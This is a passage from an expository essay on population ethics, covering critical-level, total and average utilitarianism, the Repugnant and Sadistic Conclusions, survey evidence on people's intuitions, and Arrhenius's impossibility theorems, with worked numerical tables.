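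Broome concludes that the critical level is vague. As in critical-range utilitarianism, one outcome is then clearly better than another only if it has more value at every critical level in the range. Cullity illustrates a problem with this view by comparing an outcome with four people at 10, 10, 5 and 5 to one with three people at 10, 10 and 1, where the person at 1 would have had 5 in the first outcome. The first outcome seems clearly better. But its advantage in critical-level value is 9 − c, where c is the critical level, and this is negative when c is above 9. If the range extends from 0 to 10, we therefore cannot say that the first outcome is better. Broome calls this problem greedy neutrality and accepts that any compromise over the width of the range will be somewhat counterintuitive.

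Vallentyne objects that the critical level gives too little priority to people who will exist anyway. Suppose that two people could each have welfare 6, or each have 5 alongside a third person who also has 5. The totals are 12 and 15, so the larger population has the higher value if the critical level c is below 3. Vallentyne thinks it would be wrong to choose the larger population, because doing so harms the two people who exist either way, while the third person would have no complaint if she never existed. This is an objection to using Broome's theory to decide which acts are permissible, but Broome defends it only as a theory of which outcomes are better.

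### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Broome is more cautious about adding welfare within a life than about adding it across people. In a 2022 lecture, *How to value a person's life*, he recommends adding within a life as a default until someone finds a good reason not to, and admits that the arguments for it are much less convincing than those for adding across people. A life might be better because it improves over time, reaches a high peak or stays level, and its ending might matter more than its other parts.

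In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman argues that the value of a life is not in general the sum of its momentary welfare. He compares a life that rises from a deprived childhood to success and a peaceful retirement with one that falls from a happy childhood to misery in old age. He expects most people to think the rising life better, even if both contain the same total of momentary welfare. He adds that on the additive view a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value the whole life could have, and that readers of a biography do not think its early chapters have set such limits.

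Michael Slote had explained similar judgments by giving more weight to what happens later in life. Velleman thinks timing alone cannot explain them. A politician offered ten years of success, with no other details, would have little reason to prefer having them in his fifties rather than his thirties. He would care whether the success followed a long struggle or preceded a collapse. How the struggle ended would also matter, even if he were equally well off from then on. Winning an election would show that his earlier efforts had been worthwhile, whereas winning the lottery would make them irrelevant. Velleman concludes that the value of a life cannot be calculated from momentary welfare, even with a formula that takes account of its order.

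An additivist could reply that the election winner is better off during his years in office, because achievement is part of welfare. Velleman stipulates that the two are equal at each moment, but it is hard to imagine the cases while keeping to that assumption. His argument also complicates Broome's premise that a longer life is better. Velleman compares choosing when to die with choosing how to end a story, and thinks a person can reasonably accept death even when they could have a few more good weeks.

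Cullity raises a related doubt with the example of Nelson Mandela. Mandela's welfare in prison on Robben Island was low, but Cullity thinks his life was better because he overcame that hardship. Broome could reply that Mandela's later success made the prison years good for him at the time. Cullity finds this hard to accept, and points out that it would mean working out momentary welfare from the value of the whole life, when the theory is supposed to do the reverse.

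Bramble, in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, goes further and denies that there is welfare at a moment or over part of a life. He argues that genuine welfare must be able to matter for its own sake, and that only lifetime welfare does. He suggests that a parent looking at a newborn baby wants her to have the best possible whole life, and wants her to have a happy childhood only as part of that. He also argues that if every period of a life had value in addition to the value of the whole, people would have far too much welfare, since eighty years contain about 2.5 billion seconds, and many more overlapping periods. This second argument is an objection to counting a life and its parts separately, but not to additivists such as Fred Feldman and Ben Bradley, who hold that a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments, with each moment counted once.

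If Bramble is right, only the lifetime figures at the ends of the rows are left, and there is no momentary welfare for complete utilitarianism to add up. Broome would also have to describe his populations differently, for instance as having equal pleasure at every moment instead of equal welfare. Ranking outcomes by lifetime welfare does not require a claim as strong as Bramble's. Adler (2025), in *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, defends ranking by lifetime welfare against ranking by momentary welfare, and also considers when a life's value can be calculated by adding up the value of its periods.

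## A huge population of lives barely worth living

Total utilitarianism ranks Broome's long-lived and short-lived populations as equally good because their totals are equal. The standard objection to the view concerns a population whose total is larger only because it has so many people. Parfit set out the case in *Reasons and Persons* and named it the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger imaginable population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives barely worth living.

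Philosophers usually call the happy population A and the enormous one Z. Suppose everyone in A has lifetime welfare 80 and everyone in Z has 0.1.

| | A: ten billion people at 80 | Z: ten trillion people at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 800 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Life average | 80 | 0.1 |
| Critical-level value, c = 5 | 750 billion | −49,000 billion |

Z has the larger total, as it would with any population above eight trillion. Each extra life at 0.1 adds 0.1 to the total, however many such lives there already are, so the total eventually passes any figure. In general, if A has N people at level h and everyone in Z is at level ε, Z has the larger total once it has more than Nh/ε people. Lowering ε raises this number, but it stays finite as long as ε is above zero.

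The conclusion therefore depends on each added life contributing a fixed positive amount. With a critical level of 5, a life at 0.1 contributes −4.9, so adding more such lives makes things worse. Variable-value theories avoid the conclusion by making the contribution shrink as the population grows. *Population Ethics* gives a form in which a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by f(N), where f rises with the number of people, N, but never passes some limit. If f(N) is N/(N + 10 billion), A has a value of 40, while no population of lives at 0.1 can have a value above 0.1.

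Under prioritarianism, a smaller population of lives barely worth living can outrank A. If value is the sum of the square roots of lifetime welfare, a life at 80 counts for about 28 times as much as a life at 0.1, instead of 800 times, so about 283 billion people at 0.1 are enough to outrank A. A critical level leads to a similar problem at a higher welfare level. With c = 5, a life at 5.1 contributes 0.1, and more than 7.5 trillion such lives outrank A. How troubling that is depends on how good a life at 5.1 would be.

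### From A to Z by adding people

Parfit also argued for the conclusion without assuming total utilitarianism. He compared A with two other populations. A+ contains everyone in A, just as well off as before, and another ten billion people whose lives are worse but still worth living. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off.

| | People and welfare | Total | Life average |
|---|---|---|---|
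| A | 10 billion at 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 80, 10 billion at 40 | 1,200 billion | 60 |
| B | 20 billion at 65 | 1,300 billion | 65 |

The argument has three premises.

- Mere addition: A+ is no worse than A, because the extra people have lives worth living and their existence harms nobody.
- Equality: B is better than A+, because it has the same number of people, more welfare in total and no inequality.
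- Transitivity: if B is better than A+, and A+ is no worse than A, then B is better than A.

Repeating these steps from B leads to ever larger populations with ever lower welfare, and eventually to Z. One round is enough if the addition is large. Adding 9.99 trillion people at 0.05 to A brings total welfare to 1,299.5 billion. Ten trillion people at 0.13 have a slightly higher total, 1,300 billion, and share it equally, so by the same premises they are better than A.

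Average utilitarians accept the equality premise but reject mere addition, since the newcomers lower the average from 80 to 60. Critical-level theorists reject mere addition only when the newcomers are below the critical level. With c = 5, adding ten billion people at 40 is an improvement, but adding trillions at 0.05 is not. Both must accept that people with good lives who harm nobody can make a world worse by existing. Both views also imply the "sadistic conclusion", that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good ones.

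Critical-range utilitarianism accepts both mere addition and equality, but denies that B must then be better than A. With a range from 0 to 60, A+ is neither better nor worse than A, B is better than A+, and B is neither better nor worse than A. "Better than" is still transitive here. The inference fails because "no worse than" does not mean "at least as good as". Most people who find the conclusion repugnant think A is better than Z, but critical-range utilitarianism makes the two incomparable, so it only partly supports their intuition. Temkin and Stuart Rachels instead deny that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius has proved that no theory can avoid the conclusion and also satisfy a short list of other plausible conditions.

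### The same trade inside one life

McTaggart described a version with only one life in *The Nature of Existence* (1927). He imagined a creature with as little consciousness as an oyster and very slightly more pleasure than pain. If it lived long enough, its life would contain more value than any human life of ordinary length. McTaggart expected some moralists to find this repugnant, but saw no good reason to reject it. In "Overpopulation and the Quality of Life" (1986), Parfit compared a Century of Ecstasy with a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes, and judged that the century would be better for him even though every day of the eternity would be worth living. Roger Crisp (1997) imagined a soul choosing between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster, which offers only mild pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes.

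An eternal life would have infinite total welfare, so a very long finite life is easier to compare. Suppose the excellent option contains 100 years at welfare 80 a year, and the drab option contains 100,000 years at welfare 0.1 a year. In one version, a single person lives all the years in an option, and in the other, each year is the whole life of a different person.

| | One person has all the years | Each year is a separate life |
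|---|---|---|
| Total | 8,000 or 10,000: drab | 8,000 or 10,000: drab |
| Slice average | 80 or 0.1: excellent | 80 or 0.1: excellent |
| Life average | 8,000 or 10,000: drab | 80 or 0.1: excellent |
| Critical-level value, c = 5 | 7,995 or 9,995: drab | 7,500 or −490,000: excellent |

A sum over time-slices depends only on the numbers in the grid's cells, which stay the same when the cells are moved from one row to 100,000 rows. Someone who values outcomes by this sum must therefore treat the trade the same way across people and within a life. The life average and critical-level value distinguish the two versions, but both favour the drab option for a single person, so an averagist who adds up welfare within lives avoids Parfit's case but not McTaggart's. The slice average avoids both, but it ranks a one-year life at welfare 81 above a hundred-year life at 80.

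One response is to deny, as Velleman does, that lifetime welfare is a sum of momentary welfare. The excellent century can then be the better life, although total utilitarianism still implies the Repugnant Conclusion across people. Another response is to hold that some goods are superior, so that no amount of muzak makes up for the loss of opera. Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, consider a case in which one person has some opera and everyone else has plenty of muzak and potatoes. If superior goods always take priority, the outcome would be better if that person had one more minute of opera and everyone else had a life of nothing but severe intestinal pain.

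### Accepting the conclusion or doubting the intuition

Michael Huemer, in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008), and Torbjörn Tännsjö, in "Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion" (2002), argue that Z is better. They hold that a life barely worth living is still good for the person living it, and that a theory of value should count it as good. On this view, the mere addition argument is a sound argument for a surprising conclusion.

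Twenty-nine philosophers, economists and other researchers, including Tännsjö and Broome, published the joint statement *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* in *Utilitas* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They make three claims. First, a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Second, the fact that many plausible principles lead to the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or makes sense. Third, a theory's other properties also matter and may be decisive. The signatories do not endorse the conclusion or total utilitarianism, and they leave open whether avoiding the conclusion counts in a theory's favour. A signatory could therefore still consider the conclusion a serious objection to the total view.

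The signatories disagree about the reasons for their position. Some doubt the intuition that A is better, on several grounds:

- People cannot picture trillions of lives, and are bad at judging how many small amounts add up.
- They may imagine themselves as members of each population, and so choose the one they would rather live in.
- They may think of lives "barely worth living" as bad, partly because the standard examples, such as a life of muzak and potatoes, may not be worth living at all.

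There is good evidence that people are insensitive to large numbers. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Desvousges and colleagues in which people would pay about as much to help 2,000 birds as to help 20,000 or 200,000. But the comparison between A and Z also works with smaller numbers. One life at 80 has less total welfare than a thousand lives at 0.1, and a thousand people are not hard to imagine. Someone who still prefers the single life may be misjudging what a life at 0.1 is like, or how a thousand small amounts add up, but the size of the population no longer does much to explain the preference.

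Other signatories question whether the conclusion is well defined. It assumes that we can identify a life barely worth living before deciding which additions make the world better, and Broome has doubted that we can. Others point out that a population like Z may never be possible, so following a theory that implies the conclusion need not lead to anything repugnant in practice. Another argument relies on the person-affecting view that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. If A and Z consist of different people, and a life barely worth living is the best available to each person in Z, this view may give no reason to prefer A.

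Zuber and colleagues also note that Parfit changed his mind about his method. In a 2017 article, he called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because we cannot reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible.

When Dean Spears, one of the signatories, announced the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader objected that it contained little argument and came close to an appeal to authority. Another asked how anyone could know that thirty equally prominent researchers would not say the opposite. Spears (2021) replied that the statement takes a substantive position in population ethics, and that researchers in other fields often publish joint statements about method. The objection about numbers seems right as far as it goes, since the signatories were not a sample of the field. Their agreement is evidence that implying the conclusion does not obviously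 refute a theory, but the case for that claim has to rest on the arguments they summarise.

### Adding people to an existing population

Parfit compares a world that contains only A with one that contains only Z. Budolfson and Spears argue that this comparison has made total utilitarianism look worse than its rivals. If A or Z is added to an existing population, average utilitarianism can favour Z too, as Bill Anglin noticed in 1977. Suppose ten billion people exist with a welfare of −100 each, whatever anyone does.

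| Added to ten billion people at −100 | Total | Life average |
|---|---|---|
| Ten billion people at 80 | −200 billion | −10 |
| Ten trillion people at 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten trillion people at 0 | −1,000 billion | −0.1 |

By the life average, adding the ten trillion people at 0.1 is better than adding the ten billion at 80, because the larger group does more to reduce the weight of existing people's misery in the average. Even adding ten trillion people at exactly zero, whose lives contain nothing good on balance, is better than adding the ten billion at 80. Under total utilitarianism, adding the ten billion is better than adding the ten trillion at zero. The variable-value theory above gives the opposite ranking, with scores of about −6.7 for adding the excellent lives and −0.1 for adding the neutral ones.

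Budolfson and Spears define a broader version of the Repugnant Conclusion. A theory implies it if, for any number of excellent lives and any low positive level of welfare, there is some existing population, possibly empty, to which adding enough lives at that low level would be better than adding the excellent lives. They prove that a large family of theories implies this, including total, average and variable-value theories and their prioritarian and egalitarian forms. These theories also imply a "very repugnant" version, in which the better addition also includes lives full of suffering.

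Their central condition is that, as more and more people join a population at the same level of welfare, the population becomes about as good as one of the same size in which everyone is at that level. If the original people are badly off enough, adding the excellent lives produces a population no better than one in which everyone has negative welfare. Adding enough lives at 0.1 instead produces a population about as good as a larger one in which everyone has 0.1. A larger population of equally well-off people with positive welfare is better than a smaller one in which everyone is worse off, so adding the lives at 0.1 is better than adding the excellent lives.

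Critical-level views satisfy this last principle only if zero on the welfare scale is set at the critical level. With c = 5 and the ordinary zero, each life at 0.1 contributes −4.9, regardless of who else exists. Budolfson and Spears show that both these views and views that give priority to the worst-off imply an extended form of the very repugnant version.

Budolfson and Spears conclude that the Repugnant Conclusion does not count against any theory, because no plausible theory avoids it. That reason is not enough, because the total favours the ten trillion lives at 0.1 whatever the existing population is like, whereas the average favours them only for some existing populations, and someone might reasonably prefer a theory that has the implication less often. The example could also be a further objection to averaging, since adding the lives at zero raises the average without helping the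 people who are suffering. Budolfson and Spears reply in part that any large trade of quality for quantity may be repugnant, and that any plausible theory based on welfare must allow some such trades.

### Surveys of people's intuitions

Caviola and colleagues ran nine online experiments with 5,776 participants in total to find out what people without training in philosophy think. In one experiment, with 474 Americans, some participants said what percentage of people in a world of 1,000 would have to be extremely happy, with the rest extremely unhappy, for it to be better that the world existed. Others said what percentage of everyone's time would have to be happy. The mean answers were 75.6 and 75.0 per cent, so people seem to balance happiness against suffering in much the same way across lives and within them. However, the question did not involve lives barely worth living.

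Other experiments varied the average and the total separately. When 789 participants compared populations that differed only in size, they generally preferred larger happy populations, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Another 825 participants compared populations with equal totals, such as 4,000 people at welfare level 60 and 6,000 at 40, and clearly preferred the higher average. Only 47 per cent of them correctly said the totals were equal.

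In the experiment closest to Parfit's case, 461 participants compared 1,000 people at level 100, on a scale from −100 to 100, with larger populations at lower levels. Some participants considered happy populations and others unhappy ones. The researchers told half to answer quickly and half to reflect. The table gives the mean answers for happy populations, on a scale from 1 (the smaller population is definitely better) through 4 (the two are equally good) to 7 (the larger population is definitely better).

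| Larger population | Quick answer | After reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

A billion people at 50 have 500,000 times as much total welfare as the smaller population, yet participants still leaned towards the smaller one. Insensitivity to large numbers is probably part of the reason, but the same increase in size affected answers about unhappy populations more. Caviola and colleagues think people would probably also prefer the small population to an enormous one at level 1, but they did not test this. Their data also support the suspicion that people misunderstand lives near zero. Of the 622 people recruited, 96 thought someone at level 0 would feel extremely unhappy, although the instructions described that level as neutral. The results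 above exclude these people, but the pattern was the same with everyone included.

A further experiment tested mere addition on 482 participants. They compared 1,000 people at 100 with a population containing the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 at 10, who lived too far away ever to meet the first group. The mean answer was 2.71 for participants answering quickly and 3.39 for those told to reflect, so on average they rejected the first premise of Parfit's argument. When the extra people were at 90, the means rose to 4.17 and 4.48. Yet when asked in general terms about adding happy people who were less happy than the existing average, participants tended to call it good, with a mean of 4.85 on a similar scale. Participants asked about unhappy populations even tended to favour adding 1,000 people at −90 to 1,000 at −100.

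The Unjournal, an organisation that arranges public reviews of research, commissioned two evaluations of the paper, which Reinstein summarises. One evaluator doubted that the answers reflected real moral intuitions, because so many participants could not calculate a total, and objected to treating the average of many different moral views as what "people believe". The answers did vary widely. In the mere addition experiment, when the extra people were at 10 or −10, 40 per cent of participants chose the extreme averagist answer and 7 per cent the extreme totalist one. When they were at 90 or −90, the figures were 17 and 16 per cent. In both cases, more than half answered between the two extremes. Reinstein called for replications with samples from other countries and different wording, and said his searches had found no follow-up studies.

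## Raising an average by adding or removing people

Average welfare can rise without anyone's life getting better, because it changes when people join or leave the population. Suppose a hundred people each have lifetime welfare 10, and one of two groups will join them without affecting their lives.

| Added to a hundred people at 10 | Total | Life average |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 10 |
| One person at −10 | 990 | 9.80 |
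| A hundred people at 5 | 1,500 | 7.5 |

Average utilitarianism can favour adding one person with a bad life over adding a hundred people with good lives. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (2000). Grill traces the objection to a 1995 paper by Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist.

In a large population, adding one person barely changes the average, even if her life is terrible. Adding a large enough group moves the average most of the way to the group's own level. Adding many very good lives can therefore lower the average more than adding one terrible life. If a million people are at 100, adding one person at −10,000 lowers the average to about 99.99, while adding a million people at 99 lowers it to 99.5.

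An averagist can point out that both additions lower the average, so she would rather add nobody. That makes the conclusion less shocking, but it doesn't help when she must choose one of the two additions.

Variable-value theories have the same problem. Yew-Kwang Ng's version multiplies average welfare by 1 + k + k² + …, with one term for each person and k between 0 and 1. Arrhenius sets k at 0.9 and starts with one person at welfare 100. Adding two people at 1 gives a value of about 92, which is lower than the value of about 94 from adding one person at −1.

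A positive critical level also leads to the sadistic conclusion. With c = 5, a hundred new people at 4 subtract 100 from the value of the world, while one person at −10 subtracts only 15. Arrhenius shows that such views imply a stronger conclusion, that for any population of people with bad lives, some population of people with good lives would be worse. A million people at −100 have a critical-level value of −105 million, and 106 million people at 4 have a value of −106 million. The life average avoids the stronger conclusion, since it is positive for any population of good lives and negative for any population of bad ones. Tarsney and Thomas think the stronger conclusion is arguably a greater drawback than the Repugnant Conclusion, which critical levels are meant to avoid.

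### When everyone's life is bad

Suppose only one person exists, with welfare of −100. If her welfare falls to −101 and 99 people at −99 join her, the average rises from −100 to −99.02, while the total falls from −100 to −9,902. Two newcomers at −99 would be enough to raise the average, to −99.67.

Parfit described a similar case, "Hell Three", in which sadistic tyrants make most people's lives much worse than nothing. If these people have children, the tyrants will make the children suffer slightly less than their parents. The average view implies that the parents ought to have the children, a conclusion Parfit called absurd.

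This objection is more serious than the sadistic conclusion, where the averagist could say that both additions make things worse. Here she has to say that creating people who suffer is better than creating nobody, even when it also harms the person who already exists. Total utilitarianism and views with a positive critical level avoid this, because every life at −99 lowers the value of the world. Ng's theory does not avoid it, since with k = 0.9, adding someone at −5 to a world containing one person at −100 raises its value from −100 to −99.75.

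### Removing people below the average

Another familiar charge is that average utilitarianism favours painlessly killing people whose welfare is below average. Wolff's *Mean, Mode and Median Utilitarianism* mentions executing the relatively miserable as a way to raise average happiness while lowering the total. Hurka lists seven writers who made the charge, among them Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, and argues that the charge depends on which average they meant.

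Suppose two people live through two periods. The first has welfare 10 in each period, and the second has welfare 4 in each. Both lives are good. The second person might die painlessly after the first period, without affecting the first person.

| How the numbers are combined | Both live on | The second person dies |
|---|---|---|
| Add within each life, then average the lives (life average) | 14 | 12 |
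| Average the people at each time, then add the times | 14 | 17 |
| Average within each life, then average the lives | 7 | 7 |
| Average the people at each time, then average the times | 7 | 8.5 |
| Average within each life, then add the lives | 14 | 14 |
| Add the people at each time, then average the times | 14 | 12 |
| Pool all periods of all lives (slice average) | 7 | 8 |

The life average falls because the second person still counts as one of the two people who ever lived, and her life now contains 4 units instead of 8. But the second-period snapshot no longer includes her, so its average rises from 7 to 10. A company can raise its users' average satisfaction in the same way, by driving away the dissatisfied ones.

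The first six rows are Hurka's six theories, which average over people, times or both, in either order. They cover all of human history, but Hurka notes that some averagists count only future people and times. Applying the same six calculations to the future alone makes twelve versions, and pooling time-slices adds two more.

Restricting the count to the future also brings back the killing objection. At the end of the first period, the two people have 10 and 4 units of welfare ahead of them, an average of 7. If the second person dies at once, only the other has a future, and the average is 10. To avoid the objection, an averagist therefore has to keep counting lives, or parts of lives, that are already over. But Hurka points out that counting past lives can make human extinction the better outcome. If human lives had so far contained 100,000 units of happiness on average and all future lives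 would contain 90,000, it would be better by the life average to let humanity die out, even though 90,000 is far more than the 1,000 units in the best lives today.

Averaging within each life has its own problem with killing. Killing the second person leaves the figure in the table unchanged only because her welfare is constant. If her welfare were going to fall from 4 to 3, living on would lower her average from 4 to 3.5, so her death would count as an improvement. In Hurka's example, a person has enjoyed 1,000 units a year and can expect 900 a year from now on. The theory implies that this person should not live those further happy years.

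Hurka nevertheless thinks that people who average over persons have some reason to average over the times within a life too. Sidgwick had asked how an egoist can justify giving equal weight to pleasures at different times in his own life but none to other people's pleasures. Hurka similarly asks how anyone can justify averaging over people but adding over times. An averagist could answer that an extra good year benefits someone who exists anyway, while an extra person would not have been worse off if nobody had created her. This answer relies on a disputed claim about existence and benefit, but it gives a reason for treating people and times differently.

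In a later paper, "Value and Population Size" (1983), Hurka gave another reply to the killing objection. He argued that any acceptable moral theory will include constraints against killing, so we should test principles about population only in cases where the population grows. The blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) objects that the constraints do not explain what is wrong. If lightning killed happy people whose welfare was below average, nobody would have violated a constraint, but the outcome would still be bad. It concludes that an averagist should use the average over whole lives, which already counts such deaths as bad.

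The life average also handles one kind of killing, in which the victim is replaced, better than the total does. Suppose the second person is killed after the first period and a new person lives through the second period at 6. The total rises from 28 to 30, so total utilitarianism counts the replacement as an improvement. The life average falls from 14 to 10 because the total is now divided among three lives, two of them short.

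### Defences of the average view

Pressman observes that every theory of population ethics seems to have unpalatable implications. He argues that we should endorse the average view, despite a near consensus that it is absurd. If every theory does have such implications, it is right to compare theories by how bad theirs are. But averagists still have to show that the implications of their view are less bad than those of its rivals, and the case of the person at −100 makes that difficult.

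Grill defends a more limited form of averaging. He agrees that a life with negative welfare always makes things worse, and that the importance of an existing person's welfare does not depend on how many other people there are. But future good lives seem different to him. Suppose we set up a trust fund that will benefit someone born in 2207, then learn that the population will be twice as large as we expected. Grill does not find it implausible that the benefit is worth half as much as we thought. He would therefore average only over future lives with positive welfare and value all other lives in some other way, though he leaves open how to combine the two.

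This restriction deals with the case of the person at −100, because adding people at −99 no longer improves anything. But it may not remove the sadistic conclusion. If the hundred people at 10 and the newcomers all live in the future, adding a hundred people at 5 still lowers the average from 10 to 7.5. On a combined view, that could be worse than adding one person at −10, depending on how much weight the view gives to bad lives.

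Some philosophers would defend the claim that adding good lives can make the world worse. *Killing and Average Utility* accepts this as a drawback, though a less serious one than the Repugnant Conclusion, and notes Hurka's suggestion that adding something good to a whole can similarly reduce its aesthetic value. It also argues that if the value of a life is not the sum of the value of its moments, the value of a population need not be the sum of the value of its lives.

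A commenter on the post replied with a harder case. People in the future discover that they can improve their own lives by creating simulated people, who would live for only about twenty years but would be glad to exist. If a hundred people with welfare of 10 rise to 11 by creating a hundred simulated people with welfare of 5, the average falls from 10 to 8. The averagist must object, even though the change benefits everyone who already exists and the newcomers have good lives. The blogger, who gives average welfare some weight but is not an average utilitarian, replied that people who argue this way consider only what each life is worth to the person living it, and so assume that the shape of the whole population does not matter.

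### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

The average and critical-level views both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion but imply the Sadistic Conclusion. *Revisiting variable value population principles* cites a theorem by Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005) that, under a mild regularity condition, no view that ranks populations of the same size by total welfare can avoid both conclusions. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) claims that a class of rankings avoids both without giving up standard axioms. If both results are correct, those rankings must either violate the regularity condition or not rank same-size populations by total welfare.

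Arrhenius has proved a series of more general theorems, which do not assume that welfare is added up. *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity* (Arrhenius 2022) gives a simple version with three conditions.

- Dominance addition: it is an improvement to make everyone better off and also add any number of people with good lives.
- Non-anti-egalitarianism: a population in which everyone is equally well off is better than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.
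- Quality: at least one population of excellent lives is better than any population of lives barely worth living.

The first two conditions imply that for any population of excellent lives, some population of lives barely worth living is better, which contradicts the quality condition. The argument follows the same steps as Parfit's mere addition argument, except that the first step also benefits the people who already exist. Total utilitarianism violates the quality condition, while the average and critical-level views violate dominance addition.

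Many people would give up dominance addition without much regret, so Arrhenius looked for weaker conditions. *The impossibility of a satisfactory population ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) also weakens the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, since some philosophers accept that conclusion. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs of six of Arrhenius's theorems. The sixth, which Arrhenius favours, uses four conditions.

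- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size and everyone within each is equally well off, the one with higher welfare is better.
- Non-elitism: lowering one person's welfare by a small step does not make things worse if enough worse-off people rise to her new level.
- Non-extreme priority: lowering one person's welfare by a small step does not make things worse if enough other people go from lives barely worth living to excellent ones.
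- Weak non-sadism: for some number of abominable lives, adding that many is never better than adding any number of good lives.

These conditions imply that there is some background population to which adding enough lives barely worth living is better than adding any given number of excellent lives. To prove this, Thomas starts with the excellent lives and a background population of people whose lives are barely worth living. By non-extreme priority, some of the background people can fall to abominable lives as long as enough others rise to excellent ones. By weak non-sadism, any number of lives barely worth living can then replace the abominable ones. By non-elitism, everyone with an excellent life can fall to a level barely above zero as long as enough people below that level rise to it. None of these steps makes things worse, and a small increase for everyone then makes the final population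 strictly better than the original one. The final population contains only lives barely worth living.

In the sixth theorem, the better addition can also include terrible lives. Thomas found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof of this part. Arrhenius claimed that one background population would work for any number of terrible lives, however bad, but Thomas could prove the result only if the background population may vary with the number and badness of those lives. He doubts that this change makes the conclusion much less repugnant.

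Only weak non-sadism compares populations of different sizes. The total, average and critical-level views satisfy the other three conditions, because they all rank populations of the same size by total welfare. Total utilitarianism also satisfies weak non-sadism, so it must accept the repugnant result. The average view violates it, because adding any fixed number of abominable lives to a large enough population of excellent ones barely lowers the average, while adding enough lives at 0.1 lowers it almost to 0.1. Views with a positive critical level violate it too, because on these views adding enough lives at 0.1 is worse than adding any fixed number of abominable ones.

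A theory can also avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, without ever counting the addition of good lives as making things worse, by giving up non-elitism. Theodore Sider devised a ranking that does this. It orders good lives from best to worst, multiplies the welfare of the first by 1, the second by k, the third by k² and so on, and adds the results. With k = 0.9, two people at 10 score 19, but two people at 14.8 and 5 score 19.3, although they have less total welfare and share it unequally. Sider did not endorse the ranking because of results like this.

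### Doubts about the premises

The proofs also assume that "at least as good as" is transitive. Arrhenius argues that giving up this assumption does not help much, and he shows how to prove the theorems without it. If A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, then each option is worse than another, so every choice is wrong under a theory that requires us to choose an option at least as good as all the others.

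In *Topics in Population Ethics* (2016), Thomas questions two other premises. One is inequality aversion, a condition used in some of Arrhenius's theorems, which Thomas thinks does not properly reflect egalitarian intuitions. It implies, for example, that lowering a hundred people's welfare from 80 to 0.2 does not make things worse if enough others rise from 0.1 to 0.2. Someone could care a great deal about equality and still think this change makes things worse.

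Other theorems assume that a finite series of small steps leads from an excellent life to a terrible one, with each step worth about as much as a gram of chocolate. Non-elitism is plausible only if the better-off person loses little. If some goods are superior to others, one of the steps may remove the last of a superior good, and perhaps no number of gains to worse-off people would make up for that loss. This objection does not help the average or critical-level views, because they satisfy non-elitism and violate weak non-sadism.

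Thomas finds vagueness a more promising response to the theorems. He compares many of them to the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain of sand never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Similarly, each small loss in quality of life seems acceptable in exchange for more people, but a series of these exchanges leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. If the boundary between excellent lives and lesser ones is vague, one of the exchanges may be unacceptable even though we cannot say which.

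Thomas still sees grounds for pessimism, because the theories that this leaves open have problems of their own. His example is Parfit's "Imprecise Lexical View", on which enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones, although each poorer life adds value that does not diminish as their number grows. Suppose A is a population of excellent lives, Z is a population of lives barely worth living, and Z+ is the same as Z but ten times as large. A certainty of Z+ seems better than a gamble that produces A with a small enough probability and Z otherwise. If so, A is better than Z by at most some limited multiple of the amount by which Z+ is better than Z. But if the value of extra lives does not diminish, a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than Z by more than that multiple, and is therefore better than A, which the view denies.

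## Past people, distant aliens and the choice to have a child

A couple is deciding whether to have a child. Her lifetime welfare would be 60, and her existence would not affect anyone else's welfare. On the average view, having her improves the world only if 60 is above the average for everyone else who ever lives. Suppose there are 1,000 such people, of whom 100 lived in ancient Egypt and the other 900 have an average welfare of 58. If the Egyptians' average was 40, the overall average is 56.2 and the child would raise it. If the Egyptians' average was 90, the overall average is 61.2 and she would lower it. On the total view, she adds 60 to total welfare in either case.

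McMahan raised this objection about past people in a 1981 review essay, and Parfit illustrated it with the ancient Egyptians in *Reasons and Persons*. A LessWrong post, *Average utilitarianism is non-local*, extends it from distant times to distant places. On the average view, whether to have a child can depend on whether sentient aliens live a billion light years away, how many there are and how happy they are. The poster considers this worse than the sadistic conclusion, because the view conflicts with intuition about an ordinary decision and requires knowledge of the whole universe.

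One commenter replied that every consequentialist theory depends on distant facts, since an act may have effects in the far future. The poster answered that the act can at least influence those facts. A total utilitarian couple may have to guess what their child's descendants will do, but they can ignore anyone whose life their decision won't affect.

The objection is partly that the couple cannot know how happy the Egyptians were, and partly that the Egyptians' happiness is irrelevant to their choice. McMahan suggests replying to the first part that all consequentialist theories require information nobody can get, so people have to approximate. This does not answer the second part, because even a complete record of how happy the Egyptians were would seem to give the couple no reason for or against having a child.

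### Averaging over fewer people

An averagist could leave the irrelevant people out of the average. McMahan considers averaging over everyone whose welfare we have reliable information about, or only over those still alive. In his example, we know about 10,000 living people and a million past people, all at welfare 1, and can add either 100,000 people at 5 or 1,000 people at 50.

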